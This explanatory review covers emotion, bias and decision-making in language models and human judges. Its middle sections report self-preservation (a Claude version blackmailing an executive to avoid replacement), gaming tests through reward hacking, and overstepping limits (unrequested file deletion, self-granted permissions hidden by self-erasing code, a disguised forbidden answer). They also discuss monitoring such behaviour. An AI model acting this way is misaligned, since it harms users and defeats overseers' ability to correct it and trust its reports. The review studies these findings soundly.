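The first experiments tested whether models had coherent preferences. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Most of the later tests used one small model, Qwen3-4B. A player who wants the most money on average should choose a 10 per cent chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10 on average. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first and no emotion was added, it nearly always picked the option with the higher average payoff.

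The researchers then induced emotions by either prompting the model to simulate a feeling or steering it with an emotion vector. When prompted to simulate even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. Prompting it to simulate anger made it gamble more, even when the certain amount was worth more. Steering towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the gamble was better, as frightened people do.

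Without reasoning, both methods often changed the model's tone but left its choices much the same. With reasoning, the emotion could affect the choice. In an example from the paper, the model works out that the gamble is worth more, then turns it down on the grounds that "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". A model that reasons well will be better at playing a frightened person, so its extreme caution may reflect obedience more than anything like fear.

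Steering avoids this problem because it involves no instruction. But its effects were smaller and less reliable, and did not always match those seen in people. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients and sad people more, but steering towards either emotion made Qwen3-4B give more. Tak and colleagues suggest that the anger vector might mix personal anger with moral outrage.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, also had trouble inducing the intended emotion. They steered Qwen2.5 models at one layer (a stage of processing) at a time and asked them to name their current emotion. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer at up to 29 of 88 layers, while steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than 7. In economic games, steering changed the choices of several small models,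 but often in unstable ways that did not match human behaviour.

### Biases that need no emotion

A model's answer can be illogical even when the question contains no emotional words. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. The models in the first comparison were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, in dilemmas where following a moral rule conflicted with achieving good consequences.

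Omission bias could affect the housing officer's decision about Ruth. Suppose the officer asks an AI adviser whether to begin evicting Ruth, and it answers no. If the eviction is already due to go ahead and the officer asks whether to stop it, an adviser with omission bias may answer no again. Ruth would then lose the flat she keeps in the first case, although her circumstances are the same.

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models favoured the word "no". The models often answered no to both "Should I do it?" and "Should I refrain from doing it?", a failure of logic that involves no emotional wording. The people did not share this bias.

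People may prefer inaction partly because they expect to feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. In the models, the preference seems to have come from chatbot training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. The original version, which had only learned to predict text, did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Perhaps the people who rate chatbots' answers prefer cautious ones, in which case training meant to improve the model's behavior made it less consistent.

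Larger models have less omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that reversed the result of doing nothing. Llama-3.1-8B favoured inaction in both versions of 49 per cent of the dilemmas, and Llama-3.1-70B in 11 per cent. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, so the rates would be lower for a random set. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes made them favour action in both versions instead. Without this prompt, Gemini-2.0-Flash favoured action in both versions of 23 per cent of the dilemmas, though its omission bias was only 6 per cent.

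*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers a wider range of biases in judgement and decision-making. Across 45 models, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers were consistent with a bias, and again larger models tended to do better.

Newer models still show biases when answering yes-or-no questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, with reasoning switched off or set to various levels. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly favored the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had no clear preference for either word, but tended to approve of whatever action the question named. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, the results agreed closely with their ratings on a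 graded scale, so much of the bias seems to come from forcing a one-word answer.

A human-like bias is not evidence that a model has anything like an emotion. To show that emotion affects a model's choices, researchers have to compare emotional wording with neutral wording and rule out the effect of rewording alone.

### Why the emotion experiments disagree

Emotion affected the models strongly in the punishment game, hardly at all on average in the gambling task, and to very different degrees in Saim and Jiang's ratings. Model size explains part of these differences, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less than the smallest models when someone else's emotion appeared in a sentence. But it can't explain why small models played the card game about equally well after angry and neutral openings.

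How the emotion enters the task probably matters more. In the gambling task, it came from an unrelated scene, and nobody told the model to act on it. In the punishment game, it was about the unfairness the model had to judge, and the model had just rated it. In the strongest tests by Tak and colleagues, the prompt told the model to simulate the emotion. A capable model may be good at ignoring a stray emotional word and equally good at following an instruction to act afraid. That would explain why capability seems to make models less susceptible in one experiment and reasoning makes them more susceptible in another.

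The tasks also differ in how easily a model can recover from a bad start. In the gambling task, a model sees the result of every choice and has 100 chances to improve, but a model that rates a story or decides whether to punish a stranger gets no such feedback. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models several tasks and induce the same emotion in several ways, which none of these experiments did.

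The models are also old as of December 2026. The newest in the emotion experiments, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, came out in late 2025, about a year before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Liu and colleagues tested models from January 2024 to May 2025. The gambling task and most of *Sparks of Rationality* used models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, which were well behind the leading systems even when new. These results don't establish that a leading model today would reverse a fifth of its judgements because a narrator felt a negative emotion, as Llama-3.1-8B did. It might well be unaffected by the narrator's emotion and still become far too cautious if instructed to be afraid.

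## Emotion representations inside language models

Experiments with emotional prompts can show that a language model's answers change, but not what changed inside the model. To find out, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic recorded and altered the internal activity of one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the model has emotion vectors, which can affect whether it blackmails someone or cheats at a task.

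### How the researchers found the vectors

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, which the model updates as it takes in the surrounding text. An emotion vector is a list of the same length, and it describes how the numbers tend to differ when the text involves a particular emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors in five steps:

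1. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions forbade the word itself and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each story, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories about the same emotion.
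4. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average for all the emotions. This removed whatever the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed those patterns from the vectors.

Suppose the activity were only three numbers. If the average were (5, 3, 2) for the desperate stories and (2, 3, 1) for all the emotions, the subtraction would leave (3, 0, 1). If neutral text varied mainly in the third number, the last step would set that number to zero, leaving (3, 0, 0). The "desperate" vector would then point along the first number, so a passage with activity (4, 1, 7) would score 4 for desperation, its first number.

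When the researchers steer the model by adding a vector to a layer's activity, the later layers use the altered numbers. They give the strength as a fraction of the typical size of that layer's activity. If the typical size were 8, steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.5 would add 4 to the first number, turning (4, 1, 7) into (8, 1, 7).

### What the vectors respond to

The vectors were active where expected in documents unrelated to the stories, and in messages that implied an emotion without naming it. The researchers' example for "desperate" was a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. An AI adviser reading Ruth's file might well show similar activity, but that wouldn't mean the activity changed its recommendation.

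Such messages contain many words that people associate with the emotion, so the vectors might only be detecting vocabulary. To test this, the researchers changed only a number in each message. In one message, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another, the user felt great, had no more pain and wanted help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The activity therefore reflected the danger rather than the user's cheerful mood.

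The arrangement of the vectors also resembled how people rate emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found the two dimensions along which the vectors differed most and compared them with people's ratings of 45 of the same emotions. The first dimension roughly matched valence (a correlation of 0.81), and the second arousal (0.66). In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found similar correlations with valence, peaking at 0.76 and 0.83, in two small models that anyone can download.

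Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement surprising, and thought much simpler programs might produce it too. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The method represents a story by the average of those lists, ignoring word order. It picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used others that a different model had written from the same instructions.

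Being able to read an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything more than word associations. The Tylenol test is better evidence, because the wording hardly changed. The criticism also doesn't apply to the steering experiments, as Barenholtz acknowledges. If adding a vector changes what the model does, the vector is a cause of that change, even if word associations explain what the vector contains.

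### How the vectors affect preferences

To see whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

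The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated pleasant emotion vectors. The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 per cent of them after "blissful" steering and 15 per cent after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to shift them most (a correlation of 0.85).

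This is good evidence that the vectors can change the model's stated preferences, but it is less clear how. The researchers added each vector to the description of an activity, so the "hostile" vector may have made the activity seem hostile rather than making the model hostile. They also tested only which activities the model said it would prefer, and never gave it one to do.

### Whose emotion the vectors represent

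Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "local" because they represent the emotion that matters for the current passage or the one about to come. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the vectors represent the child's fear. When the story ends, they may go back to representing the emotion relevant to Claude's own part in the conversation. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to Claude's mood.

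The researchers also compared the activity of the emotion vectors at the end of a user's message with their activity just before Claude's reply, in conversations where the two called for different emotions. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so the model does not just copy the user's emotion. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case, including one where the user complained that Claude's last answer had been useless. Activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotion better than activity at the end of the user's message did.

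Human emotions usually last longer than a sentence and can affect behavior hours later. A language model can produce a similar lasting effect because its processing of each token can draw on its activity on earlier tokens. But the evidence for this continuity is weaker than the evidence for the emotion vectors. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

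Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions, but stress that this does not imply that it feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to "memory", which a laptop has without experiencing anything. She suggests that a different word would avoid confusion, but admits that it is hard to find one.

### Blackmail and cheating

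The most worrying results come from tests of misconduct. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays Alex, an assistant that handles a fictional company's email. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of cases across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

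The "desperate" vector was active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It rose again when the model, with seven minutes left, reasoned about its own position and decided on blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail, while steering towards "calm" reduced it. When the researchers steered away from "calm", one response read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps by removing some of the model's hesitation.

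In a second test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. After its correct solution proved too slow, the model noticed that all the lists in the test shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. It passed the test without solving the problem, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed. Again, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

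When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning when it cheated included outbursts in capital letters and doubts about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical. Someone who read only the text in those cases would have seen no sign of emotion, so an assistant's even tone is a poor guide to how it decides.

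These experiments show that extra activity along the "desperate" vector can cause blackmail and cheating. They don't show how much such activity contributed to the 22 per cent blackmail rate without steering, since steering may put the model in a state it would seldom reach by itself. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that AI decides without emotion, if "emotion" is meant to include functional emotion.

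### When calm made a model more destructive

Five days later, Anthropic published results for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they make calm look less safe. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and behaviour, describes destructive actions it took while helping with software. These included deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked about a fault. Anthropic studied these actions in an earlier version of the model, which took them more often.

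The researchers cut off records of such sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while steering towards frustration or paranoia did the opposite. Vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" had the same protective effect as the unpleasant emotions. Without steering, pleasant emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think. Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones push it to stop and think.

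But elsewhere in the same system card, vectors for unpleasant emotions accompany bad behaviour. When Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality, its "desperate" vector rose as it failed repeatedly. That vector dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial special case, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof. In another session, a tool returned nothing when it should have returned results, and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. In some other cases, these vectors rose before the model cheated.

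The two sets of findings do not strictly contradict each other. Paranoia and desperation, like fear and anger, are both unpleasant and intense but can affect decisions differently, since a paranoid person looks for hidden dangers while a desperate one tries anything. The findings do rule out the simple claim that pleasant emotion vectors make a model safer.

### Peiris's alternative explanation

Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may track situations that people tend to describe in emotional words, rather than emotions themselves. Stories about people with few options and little time left are often about desperation. A model that represents "few options left" would therefore seem to have a "desperate" vector, even if its representation of the situation drove its behaviour.

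On this view, the "desperate" vector falls when the model finds a shortcut because it now has a way forward. Vectors for pleasant emotions rise before destructive actions because people usually write approvingly of someone with a clear plan and the means to carry it out. Paranoia has the same effect as perfectionism, which is not an emotion, because both belong to situations that call for care. Peiris also points to Anthropic's finding that, on tasks the models preferred, activity in the emotion vectors was related more consistently to arousal than to valence. Anthropic took this to mean that the vectors were tracking engagement and not pleasure.

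Some of Peiris's arguments are weaker. The "satisfied" vector rises when the model presents a false proof, which she finds odd for a functional emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. She also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should have made the model sound desperate, but desperate people can sound calm. Her better objection is that the functional-emotion account could explain almost anything if its defenders can match a different emotion to each kind of misconduct. They should predict beforehand which emotions will lead to which behaviour.

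The two explanations may also be more similar than they seem. If appraisal is part of an emotion, then seeing that one's options are running out might be part of desperation. A representation of that situation that pushes the model towards extreme measures would then do much of what desperation does in a person.

The practical disagreement is about what the emotion vectors fail to detect. Anthropic reports two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up their actions. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious. Anthropic analysed both episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many narrower patterns called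 features. Features related to concealment were active, but the system card doesn't report the activity of the emotion vectors.

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in these two episodes. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, the emotion vectors would be missing something important. She also proposes checking whether any features related to cheating become active in the failed tasks before the "desperate" vector rises. If they did, desperation would look more like a by-product of the situation than the cause of the cheating.

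Anthropic has the tools to run both tests. The first would be very informative about monitoring, but it would not settle whether the vectors represent emotions, because people can also deceive each other without feeling much. A more direct test would separate the situation from the emotion. Researchers could write some stories about a cheerful character who is running out of options and others about a desperate character who has plenty. They could then check which kind of story activates the desperation vector, and which kind produces a pattern that makes the model cheat when they add it to the model's activations.

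### When more of an emotion has the opposite effect

Stronger steering does not always produce more of the same behaviour. In the blackmail test, a moderate amount of "anger" made blackmail more common. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Mythos Preview has a feature for unsafe and risky code, and strengthening it made the model more likely to refuse a risky task than to carry it out. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the action and the fact that it is wrong.

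In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such effects more systematically with a method called E-STEER. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) in Qwen3-8B, a small model. They could then set each dimension anywhere from −10 to 10 and measure how well the model reasoned, wrote stories, resisted harmful requests and worked as an agent.

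Performance often rose and then fell as a dimension increased, a pattern psychologists have also found with arousal in people. The best setting depended on the task. On reasoning problems, slightly high arousal (+3) improved the success rate by 4.7 per cent over the neutral setting. The agent did best with slightly negative valence (−3), which raised its success rate by 16 per cent. The same valence cut the risk of unsafe answers by about half, which fits the finding that unpleasant emotion vectors made Mythos Preview more careful. High dominance reduced the risk even more, but partly because it made the model give generic refusals, which are safe but not useful.

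Almost any large change to a model's activity will eventually damage its output, so a curve that falls at both ends is not strong evidence of a human-like response. Sun and colleagues tested for such damage by steering with randomly chosen features. Performance varied 71 per cent less, so general damage probably does not explain the whole effect. But the chosen features might matter more than random ones for reasons unrelated to emotion. The researchers also picked the best setting for each task after trying many, which exaggerates the gains. The same settings would probably produce smaller gains on new problems.

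### Designing calmer models

Anthropic suggests that developers might reduce cheating by teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, or by strengthening their representations of calm. This could work for cheating and blackmail, but Rust notes that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" patterns made Claude more sycophantic, so it agreed with incorrect statements. Making a model calmer to prevent blackmail might also make it flatter users and delete their files without checking.

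Making a model cautious may be a better aim than making it calm. The traits "cautious" and "analytical" reduced destructive actions in Mythos Preview, and so did deliberating before acting. Developers can also change the task, for example by allowing the model to report that a programmer's requirements are impossible. This gives the model an honest alternative to cheating, which should help whether the cause of cheating is something like desperation or a representation of having no options left. The software could also require the user's permission before the model deletes files, regardless of how relaxed the model is.

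Anthropic also suggests monitoring the vectors and examining a model's work more closely when desperation or panic rises. One vector could give warning of many kinds of misconduct, including some that nobody had thought to list. But monitoring would also produce false alarms, partly because the vectors respond to other people's emotions, so a desperate email could set one off. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and the alarm goes off in 80 of those 100 and in 5 per cent of the rest. It would go off 575 times, and only about 14 per cent of the alarms would be real. The alarm would help people choose which sessions to check, but it wouldn't be enough to establish that a model had cheated.

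A monitor for desperation would also miss destructive actions that follow pleasant emotion vectors, and perhaps deliberate concealment. Developers would do better to also monitor features that respond to rule-breaking. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes acts destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware the actions are transgressive. Such activity seems to warn of destructive actions more directly than any emotion does.

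### The risk of teaching concealment

Developers could also train a model never to sound upset. Anthropic warns that this might teach the model to hide the underlying representations rather than remove them, and that a model that learned to hide one thing might learn to hide others. When researchers steered a model, it cheated while sounding composed, which shows that a model's tone can differ from its internal activity. Because steering produced this mismatch, the result does not show that training would do the same.

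Letting a model express emotion freely also has a drawback, because its own words can influence what it does next. In one failed session, Mythos Preview wrote the comment "This is getting desperate" in its code, which might have encouraged more desperate attempts. It would probably be safer for the model to report the problem plainly, for example by writing that it has failed a dozen times and that the only solution left would break the rules. A user could act on that information without interpreting the model's tone.

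Anthropic also proposes adding more examples of people who stay resilient under pressure, and who are warm without losing their judgement, to the text that models first learn from. This is a sensible place to intervene because the emotion vectors come largely from this early training, and their activity in Mythos Preview was mostly similar before and after its later training. The examples would have to show good conduct as well as composure, because a model could learn the wrong lesson from a character who stays calm while breaking a rule.

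## Human judges and language models deciding the same cases

Researchers can compare human judges with language models by giving both the same case file and changing legally irrelevant details. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, and his colleagues have run several such experiments with judges. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have repeated two of them with language models.

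### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting crimes against civilians by forces he had supplied. His lawyers argued that the prosecution also had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards those crimes. The judges could uphold or reverse the conviction.

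The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier tribunal decision that prosecutors need not prove specific direction, which supported the conviction. The others read a decision that prosecutors must prove it. The defendant was one of two invented men. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped to lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither man's later behaviour had any bearing on what the prosecution had to prove.

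Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, but the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. In their written reasons, they discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

Researchers usually describe this result as an effect of sympathy, though nobody measured what the judges felt. The two men also differed in nationality, and a judge might have taken Horvat's remorse as a sign that he never meant to help criminals. But no judge gave that reason, and sympathy or dislike is the most natural explanation.

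The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, so each version had only about eight. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a larger experiment of the same kind, with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

Sympathy also affected judges in shorter tests. *Emotional Influences on Judges*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how three researchers asked judges whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counted as forgery. When the defendant had come to earn money for his sick daughter, 44 per cent of the judges said yes, compared with 60 per cent when he was hunting someone who had stolen from a drug cartel.

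### GPT-4o on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions of the war crimes appeal 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 American law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). The table gives the approximate percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

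| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most in the first row, where the law favored upholding the conviction and sympathy favored reversing it. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges mostly reversed it. Overall, precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not. The same was true of the students.

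The judges upheld Horvat's conviction about twice as often when the precedent was against it as when the precedent supported it. Neither following the law nor feeling sorry for him would explain that, and with so few judges it may be chance. The figures are corrected for three judges who voted to reverse but gave written reasons for upholding the conviction. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's answers.

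GPT-4o did not always follow precedent either. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions, a larger share than the students did. Posner and Saran suggest that it is biased towards upholding decisions because appeal courts usually do so. It was also not fully consistent, as 24 of its decisions changed when they repeated the 100 runs later with the same settings.

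Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges often consider sympathy, but this did not make it more lenient towards Horvat. It sometimes acknowledged his work for reconciliation, then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, its answers did depend on the defendant. They say this brought it closer to the judges, but they also report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of leniency.

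They think GPT-4o may have learned the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply rules and ignore everything else. This is plausible because judges leave sympathy out of their written reasons. A model trained on those reasons would learn how judges justify their decisions, but might not learn what else influences those decisions.

The experiment used only one case, and 100 runs of one model are not like 100 different judges. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o to read in full, so it worked from its own summaries of them. Posner and Saran later tested newer models, most of which could read the full documents. Of eight sets of runs with the full documents, three showed more leniency towards the sympathetic defendant, one showed less, and four showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed subtle cues about his character. But those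 cues were also in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full, so differences between the models seem a more likely explanation.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran also repeated an experiment with a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

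Some judges sat in Wyoming, whose clear rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where Parker and the driver both lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and whether Parker or the driver was the more sympathetic person.

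The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 per cent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times, and it was correct every time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or the model, so it does not explain why the judges departed from the law.

The figure of 52 per cent makes the judges look worse than they probably were. Of the 61 judges, 48 decided the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. One judge there chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, which is at least arguable. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of the 13 judges (77 per cent) were correct. The judges also had a time limit and no clerks to help them.

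Posner and Saran suggest that some judges wanted Parker to be fully compensated, whether or not they found her sympathetic. The judges applied the $250,000 limit in only 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. However, a breakdown of the decisions gives this explanation less support:

- When the law called for the limit, 9 of 28 judges applied it (32 per cent).
- When the law did not call for it, 10 of 33 judges applied it anyway (30 per cent).

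A wish to compensate Parker could explain why 19 judges wrongly avoided the limit, but not why 10 wrongly imposed it. Many seem to have been confused. In 14 of the 26 mistaken South Dakota decisions, the judge considered where the two people lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. Holste and Spamann (2023) warn in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that unexplained variation in judges' decisions could come from the law or from something else. Here, some of the variation may come from different readings of a vague standard.

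Other models' accuracy varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were correct only half the time. GPT-4o was correct in 90 per cent of its runs, and all its mistakes gave Parker the full $750,000. In a third of those mistakes, it gave Nebraska's lack of a limit as a reason. It may have leaned towards full compensation, but it also often made the judges' mistake about where people lived. None of the models favoured the more sympathetic person.

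### Sentences after a football defeat

Judges in an experiment know that their decisions won't send anyone to prison. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied real sentences in Louisiana, where the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team has an enormous following. They examined 9,234 cases, handled by 209 judges, of young people convicted of a first offence between 1996 and 2012.

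They used bookmakers' predictions to separate surprise from ordinary disappointment, counting a defeat as an upset if LSU had been expected to win by at least four points. In the working week after an upset, sentences were about 32 days longer, an increase of 6 per cent. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 6 to 58 days, partly because there were only 14 upsets. Defeats in games expected to be close and surprise victories had no significant effect, and the effect of an upset disappeared after a week.

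The increase was about 72 days for judges with bachelor's degrees from LSU. For other judges it was 11 days, which was not statistically significant. This supports the idea that the judges' own disappointment caused the increase, although lawyers and defendants may have been upset too. Black defendants received about 43 extra days and white defendants about 5. The evidence for this racial difference is weaker than for the overall effect, but it suggests that a judge's bad mood may affect some defendants more than others.

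The Louisiana study of sentencing after upset losses is better evidence than the study of parole decisions after lunch, whose critics doubted that the order of cases was random. Louisiana assigns cases to judges at random, and upsets are hard to predict. The study also helps balance the weak results of the disgust experiments, perhaps because a fan cares more about a lost game than about a bitter drink, and because Louisiana judges have a lot of freedom in setting the length of a sentence. The losses did not affect whether judges chose custody or probation.

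### Errors or discretion

Legal formalists think judges should decide cases by the legal rule alone, regardless of their sympathies or the consequences. By that standard, GPT-5 made no errors and the human judges made many. Legal realists argue that morality, policy and personality influence judges' decisions. Many also think judges should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice. If they are right, a machine that never does so lacks something important.

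No reasonable realist would defend longer sentences after a football defeat. The emotion is unrelated to the case, so removing it would be an improvement on either view. The forgery case is harder to dismiss, because a father's reason for entering the country affects how much he deserves punishment, though not what "forgery" means. The researchers who ran that experiment object that sympathy "creates different law for different people". In another of their tests, judges awarded 50 per cent more in punitive damages against a polluter from another state than against a local one, so fellow feeling can also make judges harsher towards outsiders.

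Realists can reply that no legislature foresees every case. Posner and Saran argue that judges' departures from rules can avoid absurd results and maintain public confidence in the law. They also value judges' differences in experience and outlook, which copies of one model would lack.

A further argument against GPT-4o is that it cannot be a better judge than professionals because its decisions resembled those of law students, who are not better judges either. This does not follow, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work, such as running a trial or assessing a witness, and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact about a defendant. Experience might teach judges when to make an exception, but it might also teach them that they can favour people they like without being noticed. The war crimes experiment cannot show which of these happened.

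Some decisions can be checked against an independent standard. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The law there tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will fail to return to court, and a program that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by about 42 per cent without increasing crime. Most legal disputes have no comparable outcome to measure, so we cannot tell which judge decided better by counting departures from a rule.

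### When the rule is cruel

In one version of the case, Parker's accident happened in Kansas and her case is in Wyoming. The rule is clear and leaves her with a third of what a court decided her injuries were worth. GPT-5 applied the limit on damages in all 50 runs. Three of the five human judges did the same, and the other two refused, citing a public policy exception.

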